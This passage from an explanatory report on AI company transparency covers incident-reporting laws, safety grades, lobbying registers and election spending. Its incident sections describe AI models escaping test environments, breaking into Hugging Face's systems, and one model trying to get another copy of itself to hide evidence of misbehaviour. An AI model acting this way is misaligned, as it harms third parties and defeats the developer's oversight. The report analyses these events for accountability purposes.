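| For officials | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Includes incident reports | Full framework, report on each model, incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
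| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalties in both states are much lower than legislators first proposed. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. OpenAI would take in $1 million in about ten minutes at its press-reported annualized revenue of $50 billion, though a company could be fined for several violations.

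Only large developers are liable for the penalty, and only California's attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but that section sets no penalty if they don't.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires audits from 2028, under SB 315. A published framework shows only what a company promised, but an audit could test whether the company followed it. Readers can check the enacted text for which companies must have an audit, who may carry it out and how much of the result becomes public.

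Incident reports in California go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A report gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain them through a records request. Every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to National Law Review.

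Annual state reports on incidents begin on 1 January 2027, but they will be anonymised, as another law firm, Kilpatrick (2025), notes. They may show how many incidents developers reported, but they won't break the number down by company.

### What counts as an incident

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

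The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth, as Regulatory Oversight (2025) summarises it, is a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls outside testing and significantly increases catastrophic risk. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm.

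According to KQED, the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law because it caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and because it happened during a safety evaluation. The lack of harm is the stronger reason. New York's law has the same exclusion for evaluations. As worded in IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and a test of hacking ability doesn't clearly qualify. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which OpenAI could contest.

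In the EU, signatories to the safety chapter have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is killed or injured. That wording seems to come much closer to covering the Hugging Face attack, though it is uncertain whether it applies to an unreleased model in a test.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could bypass another party's security and expose confidential information. Fortune (2026) points out that this goes beyond reporting, because a developer can report only the incidents it detects.

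### When the public found out

A single figure for delay may not show whether a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to disclose it, so the table lists the dates separately. The dates of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's August incident report, and those for Anthropic come from the Anadolu news agency. The other dates come from KQED, Engadget and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A dash marks a date that none of these three outlets gives.

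| Incident in 2026 | Event | Company knew | Victim or authorities told | Public | Revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Victim detected it; authorities — | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI pre-release model leaves its test environment and posts to GitHub, a code-sharing site | — | — | — | 20 July | OpenAI |
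| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |

OpenAI went public one day after it connected the Hugging Face attack to its own models, but ten days after the attack began. Even if the incident had been reportable, California's deadline would have been 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July. A stricter deadline would therefore have made no difference here, but better monitoring might have. Hugging Face had already detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

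Anthropic disclosed its incidents about three months or more after the earliest one. Without knowing when Anthropic found out, readers can't tell how much of that delay was due to late detection. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

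An evaluator may also learn of incidents before the public does. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions internal incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. The report gave readers a general warning almost four weeks before the Hugging Face announcement, but not the details needed to judge how serious those incidents were.

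The published cases are also a small and self-selected sample. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to Reuters. That total can't serve as a score because the severity of the incidents is unknown, but it shows how little we can conclude from counting public announcements.

Counting incidents would also penalise companies for candour. In late July KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. That finding predates the autumn's disclosures, so anyone scoring Google or Meta needs to search for later announcements and record the same dates. A fair score would measure how quickly and fully a company disclosed each known incident, not the number of incidents.

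On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents. Reuters reports that the company promised to err towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". An assessor can now check the dates of later incidents against that promise.

### Alleged breaches

The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

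OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model lacked that ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

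OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project also argued that this evidence couldn't rule out the ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

Much therefore depends on whether OpenAI clarified its rule or changed it. When a company first explains a condition in the system card for the model it is releasing, outsiders cannot hold it to that condition beforehand. This is a weakness in OpenAI's disclosure even if its reading of the rule is correct. A court would have to decide whether it is also a breach. SB 53 excuses some false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it lists failure to follow a framework as a separate violation. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

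California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but on other grounds. Reuters describes claims that OpenAI misled consumers about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, but mentions none under SB 53. The state had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

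Part of California's suit against OpenAI concerns disclosure. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint as alleging that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little beyond public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its effort since the attack had been extensive and transparent, including detailed technical and independent reports, and that it would keep working with the attorney general. It also objected that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

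An assessor should label both the Midas Project's claim and the state's suit as allegations, because neither has established a breach. The suit could still change how much weight to give voluntary statements. If the state wins on its consumer-protection claim, a company could face legal consequences for misleading safety statements that no AI law required.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

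In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on safety. The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Information sharing has the most indicators, with ten.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Information sharing |
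|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies got a higher grade for information sharing than overall, and Meta got the same grade on both. Anthropic had the widest gap, at three steps. The overall grade is a poor measure of disclosure, because a company can describe its practices fully and still lose marks for the practices themselves. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable AI, was a D+.

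The two columns still rank the companies in almost the same order. This may be because careful companies are more open, but the method also contributes. Reviewers worked from public material and a voluntary company survey, so when a company disclosed little, they had less to credit in every other domain.

The letter grades make some small differences in score look larger. The scores fit a scale on which a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. OpenAI's drop from a C+ in the previous edition to a C may therefore reflect a very small change in score.

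Seven reviewers gave each domain a letter grade and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a company or whether a few strict or generous ones moved its average. They also can't trace Anthropic's score of 2.66 to particular answers. One of the reviewers heads Encode, whose general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's compliance with SB 53.

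Reviewers with discretion can also give a company credit for its regulatory environment as well as its disclosures. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety framework, but each received a D- in that domain, which the institute says largely reflects Chinese regulation. That may be reasonable in a judgement of safety, but a measure of disclosure should give no credit for an unpublished framework.

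The White House study by Wang and colleagues used a fixed rubric instead of reviewers' discretion. OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The two studies disagree on the leader partly because they measure different things at different times, so neither ranking refutes the other. A rubric lets a company dispute a particular point and another researcher check it. But a thin document can earn the same point as a thorough one, and a panel of experts would notice the difference.

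The evidence for the index stops at 3 June 2026, before METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the Hugging Face attack and the Astra card, so some of it is out of date. For example, the institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before using a model broadly within the company rather than afterwards, and OpenAI reports in the Astra card that it now requires alignment tests before internal use. An assessor can update the index by starting from the full report, which lists every indicator and the evidence for each company, and scoring the disclosures with a fixed rubric.

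## Tracing lobbying through the registers

A company that lobbies Congress or the executive branch must file its LD-2 report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, and the House and Senate publish the reports in searchable databases. The latest reports are for the third quarter and were due on 20 October. The fourth-quarter reports, due on 20 January 2027, will cover the weeks of Anthropic's stock market listing and California's suit against OpenAI.

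Even companies with small lobbying operations have to report. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A person counts as a lobbyist if they are paid to make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months.

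### An LD-2 report, field by field

| Field | What the filer enters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and client | Who files, and for whom; a company with its own lobbyists is both | One corporate group may file under several names |
| Amount | A good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000 | Already includes fees to outside firms |
| Issue codes | Broad subjects such as taxes, trade or defense | AI has no code of its own |
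| Specific issues | Bills and topics, in free text | No position and no spending per bill |
| Bodies contacted | House, Senate, federal agencies | No officials' names, no number of meetings |
| Lobbyists | People who lobbied on that subject | Leaves out executives who lobby only now and then |

An outside lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, so searching for a company as a client brings up its own report and those of every firm it hired. To find what the company spent, a reader should use only the company's own report. If the company has no lobbyists of its own, it files no report, and the reader should add up the firms' reports instead.

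The amount covers staff pay, overhead, travel, background research and the lobbying share of trade association dues. It also covers work by people who don't count as lobbyists. If a chief executive flies to Washington to lobby an official, the company includes the cost of the trip but doesn't list the executive as a lobbyist unless lobbying takes up enough of their time. This matters for AI companies whose founders may be the best-known people lobbying for them.

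Under the House guidance, filers should describe each specific issue clearly enough for a member of the public to understand what the company was interested in, including which part of a long bill. A bill number alone is not enough. For each new lobbyist, filers also state whether the person held certain government posts in the previous 20 years, so the reports are useful for finding former officials.

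### What the reports leave out

Anthropic's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2026 is fairly detailed. According to Infobae (2026), it lists AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, President Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data center companies pay electricity costs that households now bear. The report shows that Anthropic lobbied on the AI Overwatch Act, but not whether it wanted the export controls tighter, looser or worded differently.

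OpenAI reported lobbying on safety oversight, cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. It contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State Departments, and the Small Business Administration. Its report doesn't show how much of the $1.53 million it spent went to each subject.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a declared expense doesn't show that a proposal passed or that the company got favourable treatment. Commentators often infer more from the totals than they show. LD-2 reports don't record whether money was spent for or against regulation, so they can't support the claim by the head of Alliance for Secure AI Action, a non-profit, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*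 (2026), which quotes him, notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight.

Lobbying through trade associations is only partly visible. A company has to ask each association what share of its dues goes to lobbying and include that share in its own total, but readers can't see the amount for each association or what the association did with it. Associations file their own reports. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The coalition's LD-2 total doesn't show how much came from each member.

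Adding companies and associations together may also count the same dues twice. Issue One, a campaign group for political reform, put first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at a combined $20 million in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). If that figure is a simple sum, it includes some of the companies' money once as dues and again as the associations' spending.

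Money for a think tank counts as lobbying only if it supports lobbying contacts, for example by funding research prepared for use in them. A general grant to a think tank that then publishes its own paper on AI policy doesn't count, even if the paper is influential. Strategic advice may not count either. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that TurbineOne, a defense AI company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on how to present its views on AI, but that the firm isn't registered to lobby for it, so nobody discloses the fees.

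### The accounting methods

Companies can calculate their lobbying total in two ways. Method A uses the lobbying statute's definition, which covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and a long list of executive branch officials, plus the work that supports those contacts. Method C uses the definition in section 162(e) of the tax code, which companies already apply because they can't deduct lobbying costs from their taxable income. Method B is a similar option for charities. A filer that chooses Method B or C must use it for the whole calendar year.

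Method A leaves out lobbying of state governments and the cost of advertisements urging the public to contact their representatives. Method C includes both, and companies are not allowed to subtract them to make the figures comparable. But Method C uses the tax code's list of executive branch officials, which is much shorter. A meeting with a mid-level political appointee at the Commerce Department would usually count under Method A but not under Method C. Either method can therefore give the higher figure, depending on where a company lobbies.

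Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic used the lobbying statute's definition of lobbying, while Nvidia used the tax code's. Nvidia had the highest third-quarter total of the three, at $2.15 million to Anthropic's $2.11 million. The $40,000 gap doesn't show that Nvidia lobbied more, because the two estimates are based on different definitions.

### Two totals for one quarter

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported spending a combined $5.79 million on lobbying. The news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put their spending at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributed the $1.7 million gap to different accounting methods.

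The choice of method affects the figure each company reports, but it can't explain the difference between the two totals if both come from the companies' own reports. The three reported figures add up to $5.79 million whichever methods the companies used. More likely, POGO added the reports of outside lobbying firms to the companies' reports, which already include the firms' fees.

Second-quarter figures provide a check. POGO's total rose 23% from the first quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for the second. Nvidia's second-quarter figure comes from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

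| $ million | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| Sum of the companies' own reports | 4.42 | 5.79 |
| POGO's total | about 6.1 | about 7.5 |
| Gap | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |

The gap stayed the same while the companies' own spending rose by 31%. Retainers to outside firms would produce this pattern, because they tend to change little from quarter to quarter.

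Nvidia's figures support the same conclusion. Infobae reports that Nvidia's quarterly spending grew 53.5% from the second quarter to the third and reached $6.04 million for the year so far. Nvidia's own reports show growth of 72%, from $1.25 million to $2.15 million. With the first-quarter figure of $1.3 million from Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*, the nine-month total is about $4.7 million. Infobae's figures could come from adding payments to outside firms on top of Nvidia's own reports. If those payments were the same amount, *x*, every quarter, growth of 53.5% would require (2.15 + *x*) / (1.25 + *x*) = 1.535, which makes *x* about $0.43 million. Adding that amount to each of the three quarters gives a total of $6.0 million, almost exactly Infobae's figure.

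This circumstantial evidence strongly suggests double counting but doesn't prove it. A reader could settle the question by adding up the amounts in the third-quarter reports in which outside firms name Nvidia, Anthropic or OpenAI as their client. If the total is about $1.7 million, the firms' fees explain the gap. Until someone does this, $5.79 million is the safer figure, because anyone can trace it to three documents.

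### The 2026 series

The table gives company totals from the press, in millions of dollars. Most of the first-half figures come from Axios's first-quarter story and its *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Microsoft's first-quarter figure comes from Issue One's list, which the Tech Oversight Project published. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). A dash marks a total that none of these outlets reported, which can be found in the company's own LD-2 report.

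| Company | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | — | — |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | — |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 2.69 | — |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending is growing quickly from a low base. Anthropic reported $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $3.1 million for the full year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Including the third quarter, the 2026 totals are $5.64 million for Anthropic and $3.75 million for OpenAI.

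The larger companies' totals change much less. A year earlier, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) gave third-quarter figures of $5.8 million for Meta, $4.4 million for Amazon, $3.6 million for Google and $2 million for Microsoft. Meta's total rose by only about $100,000 over the next year, while Congress and the White House became far more interested in AI. Its AI lobbying may have grown much more if it spent less on other subjects.

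These totals cover everything a company lobbies on. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) lists Amazon's subjects in one quarter: online platforms' liability for what users post, satellite communications, AI, music licensing, taxes, fraud, trade and telehealth. The LD-2 gives no amount for each subject, so Amazon's total is best treated as an upper limit on its reported spending on AI lobbying. Meta may have spent no more than Anthropic on AI lobbying, even though Meta's first-quarter total was more than four times Anthropic's.

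Anthropic's total is a closer measure of its AI lobbying, because AI is its whole business, but it still covers more than AI regulation. In the first quarter, the subjects Anthropic lobbied on included Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policy, which were central to its dispute with the Pentagon. Part of that quarter's record spending may have gone toward defending its access to government contracts.

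The figure for a corporate group also depends on which legal entities it includes. Issue One's first-quarter list puts Alphabet at $4.1 million, while Axios puts Google, its main subsidiary, at $2.9 million. The difference could come from separate reports by other Alphabet companies or from outside firms' fees. Bloomberg Government's analysis combines three Google entities and two OpenAI ones. A search for xAI should also cover SpaceX.

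### Counting AI lobbyists

Nobody can add up spending on AI lobbying, so researchers have counted lobbyists instead. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

They searched the House's lobbying data for reports that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers or a few related terms such as "facial recognition". Ninety percent of the lobbyists they found in 2025 had reports that mentioned artificial intelligence itself. They counted each lobbyist once a year, regardless of how many clients the lobbyist had. A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one report and spent the rest of the year on farm subsidies therefore counts the same as one who worked only on AI.

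Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist who works for several clients is counted once for each. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022, and companies or their trade groups accounted for 82% of them. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, Amazon 48 and Google 45.

Some of this growth could come from wording. A software company that lobbied on "automated decisions" in 2021 may lobby on the same thing today and call it AI. The search also misses lobbyists who describe their work in other terms, as Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge. For example, one who writes "energy infrastructure" may be working on data centers. Other influence happens outside the lobbying system, such as when the federal energy regulator and grid operators consult interested companies.

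Bloomberg Government measured money instead and found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The total leaves out companies' own reports. It could include work unrelated to AI when a firm's report covered several subjects, and the keywords used to identify AI work included "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses". By this measure, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid lobbyists more than Anthropic did, but the comparison excludes Anthropic's own staff. The total is useful for following the market for outside lobbyists but not for ranking companies.

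Adding up individual companies' lobbyist headcounts could also count some people twice. Issue One found 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, 30 of whom worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026) found 324 lobbyists in the second quarter.

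### Brussels and Sacramento

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly run the EU Transparency Register. Registration is required for certain kinds of access, such as meeting a Commissioner, but is not a general legal duty. As well as direct contact with officials, the register covers communication campaigns, position papers and opinion polls intended to influence EU policy, much of which a US company could leave out of an LD-2 report.

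Companies on the register name the EU proposals they work on and the associations they belong to, and state how many people do the work and how much of their time it takes. Readers can also see the Commission's published meetings with each company, including the date and subject. These meeting records are the most useful addition to the US record, because an LD-2 report names an agency but doesn't show whether the company met its officials once or 20 times.

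The EU register is weakest in its cost figures. Companies estimate their costs for a whole year and report a band, for example €100,000 to €199,999. If ten companies each report a band €100,000 wide, their combined spending could fall anywhere in a range €1 million wide. A company can also increase its spending by half without leaving its band, or move into a higher one with a very small increase. The figures often cover a financial year that ended months earlier, so they can't be compared directly with US figures for a recent quarter.

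Lobbying on SB 53, California's AI safety law, took place in Sacramento, so a company using Method A would not include it in its federal total. Companies that lobby the state file quarterly reports with California's Secretary of State, listing the bills they lobbied on, the state agencies they lobbied, and their payments to lobbying firms. Anyone studying a developer's influence on AI safety law may find these reports more useful than the company's LD-2 reports for the same months.

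California's amounts are exact, but adding them to federal totals gives a misleading sum. California counts payments for urging other people to contact state officials, whereas Method A leaves out the cost of comparable advertising aimed at Congress. The problem is worse for companies that use Method C, such as Nvidia, because their federal totals already include state lobbying. Adding Nvidia's California spending to its LD-2 total would count that money twice. Keeping a separate column for each register is safer.

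### Scores for lobbying disclosure

Few existing scores measure lobbying disclosure well. The CPA-Zicklin Index, which ranks companies' political disclosure, covers election spending but not lobbying. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) scores 14 large technology companies on more than 300 aspects of their policies, but it concentrates on corporate governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Microsoft came first with 50%, a score that mostly reflects those three areas. The index does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

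The Alliance has a separate indicator for responsible lobbying, which it applies to large companies in many industries. It covers whether a company publishes a policy on lobbying and political engagement, states that it makes no political contributions, discloses what it spends on lobbying, and requires outside lobbyists to follow its policy.

These basic questions are reasonable, but they separate US developers poorly. The law already requires any developer with its own federal lobbyists to report its lobbying spending, so credit for an LD-2 report would reward compliance rather than openness. The question about political contributions is about conduct, not disclosure, and a company that gives openly would score lower than one that gives nothing. None of the four parts covers which bills a company lobbied on or what it wanted, so two companies on opposite sides of the same bill could get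 the same score.

Only voluntary disclosure can fill that gap. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 before it became law. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that OpenAI opposed state-level regulation. After the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. A lobbying report that listed "AI safety oversight" could describe either support or opposition. To find out what a company wanted, a reader has to match each bill in its reports with a letter, blog post or testimony from around the same date. A statement in favour of "sensible regulation" is too vague to match with any bill.

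A company's published positions may also differ from what its lobbyists ask for in private, and outsiders usually can't check. A dated statement on a named bill still deserves credit because lawmakers who met the company can contradict it.

Some large publicly traded companies, including Microsoft and Alphabet, publish lists of the trade associations they belong to. Readers can use these lists to find the associations' own LD-2 reports. The lists are much more useful if they also show how much the company pays each association, what share of that goes to lobbying, and where the company disagrees with the association. A company with its own lobbyists already has to obtain the lobbying share to complete its LD-2 report, so publishing the figure for each association would take very little extra work.

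## Tracing election spending to the company behind it

A lobbying report names the company that paid for the lobbying, but an election spending report usually names a committee, such as Think Big or Jobs and Democracy. Whether a reader can find out whose money the committee spent depends mainly on the channel the money went through.

### Four channels

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress or the presidency, but companies can give unlimited amounts to super PACs. Super PACs may not donate to candidates, but they can pay for independent expenditures, which are advertisements and other messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate, made without coordinating with any campaign.

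| Channel | Whose money | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gift to a super PAC | The company's | Company's name, date and amount | Little, if the company gives directly |
| Company gift to a 501(c)(4) group | The company's | Usually nothing, unless the company announces it | The donor, and often what the money paid for |
| Company PAC | Employees' | Larger donors and every candidate who received money | The company's costs of running the PAC |
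| Personal gift by an executive or owner | The individual's | Name, employer, date and amount | Whether the person acted for the company |

A company PAC is the easiest to recognise, because its name must include the company's. Employees may each give it up to $5,000 a year, and it may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. Because these limits are low, its records are more useful for learning which politicians the company wants to be on good terms with than for measuring its influence on an election.

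Money is hardest to trace when it passes through a 501(c)(4) non-profit. The non-profit can give to a super PAC, which then reports the non-profit as the donor but not the non-profit's own donors. If the non-profit buys election advertisements itself, it has to name people who gave for that purpose, but not those who gave for its general work.

Federal contractors cannot legally give to super PACs that are active in federal elections, but their executives can give their own money. Several frontier developers sell to the US government, so a developer may be missing from a super PAC's donor list only because the law bars it from giving.

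### Reading a super PAC's report

Super PACs report what they receive and spend on the FEC's Form 3X, but some of this information arrives after the election. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, filed its *FEC Form 3X* (2026) on 3 December, a month after the midterm elections. The report covers 15 October to 23 November, when the committee took in $9.9 million and paid out $170.7 million. On election day, 3 November, voters could not have looked up anyone who gave to the committee after 14 October.

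A super PAC has to report larger independent expenditures within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election. Voters can therefore quickly see that a committee is attacking a candidate, but may have to wait weeks or months to learn who paid.

A reader can search the FEC's records of independent expenditures for a candidate's name to find which committees spent money on the race. Each committee lists its donors on Schedule A of its Form 3X. If a donor is another committee, the reader checks that committee's donors too, and continues until reaching a person, a company or a non-profit that doesn't name its donors. Money that came through such a non-profit is best recorded as undisclosed.

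Transfers between committees are easy to count twice. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October. It gave about $47 million of this to other committees and spent nothing directly on independent expenditures. Adding the $47 million to what those committees spent on advertisements would count much of the same money again.

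### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation and a single set of national AI rules. It works through American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats.

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) lists the group's donors as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Brockman's wife Anna is also a major donor, but OpenAI itself isn't on the list.

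Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm, gave $25 million each, according to filings reviewed by Fortune and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had received $75.98 million in total by 14 October, so the Brockmans and all other donors together had given it at most about $26 million by then. They may have given more since, or given to other groups in the network.

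The network has announced fundraising totals much higher than $76 million. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported a claim of more than $140 million in the spring. Those totals include affiliated groups and may include pledges not yet paid. Some of the money may also have gone to Build American AI, the network's non-profit arm. The $76 million figure is safer because readers can trace it to a filing.

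Most of the $47 million in transfers can be accounted for. The network had spent about $34 million on federal races by 20 October. In late October it held about $34 million in cash, roughly $10 million of it outside the main committee. Another $3 million had gone to American Mission Florida, a state committee. The federal spending, the cash outside the main committee and the Florida money add up to about $47 million. The match is approximate because the dates differ slightly and the affiliates have other income and costs, but it leaves little room for a large hidden use of the transfers.

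It is less clear who ultimately received the network's spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an Intercept investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges this breaks FEC disclosure rules. The allegation concerns where the money went, so it doesn't cast doubt on the list of donors.

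### Anthropic and Public First

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group that supports stronger AI safeguards. It is tied to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, Defending Our Values backs Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 21 July. No election law required it to announce either gift, so it deserves credit for disclosing them. In April, Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor. CNBC reported that the group had raised $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift. Most of the other $60 million can't be traced to named donors. The group's leader, former congressman Brad Carson, said some of its money came from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

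The published evidence doesn't show Anthropic's $40 million reaching the super PACs. A spokesman told CNBC that the first $20 million was restricted to educating the public on AI policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its money on elections. In a separate gift, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the Public First network $1 million.

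Even with a restriction of this kind, a gift can still increase election spending, because money is interchangeable within an organisation. If Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's gift freed other donors' money for elections. If the group expanded its educational work by $40 million, the gift did not free any money. Outsiders would need the group's budget to know which happened. Its annual tax return will show its political spending and its grants to other groups, but not its donors' names, and may not appear until long after the election.

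An assessor can therefore record that the company gave $40 million to a politically active non-profit, with a stated ban on using the money for elections. Calling a super PAC "Anthropic-backed" is reasonable shorthand for its connections, but it doesn't show that the company's money bought a particular advertisement.

### New York's 12th district

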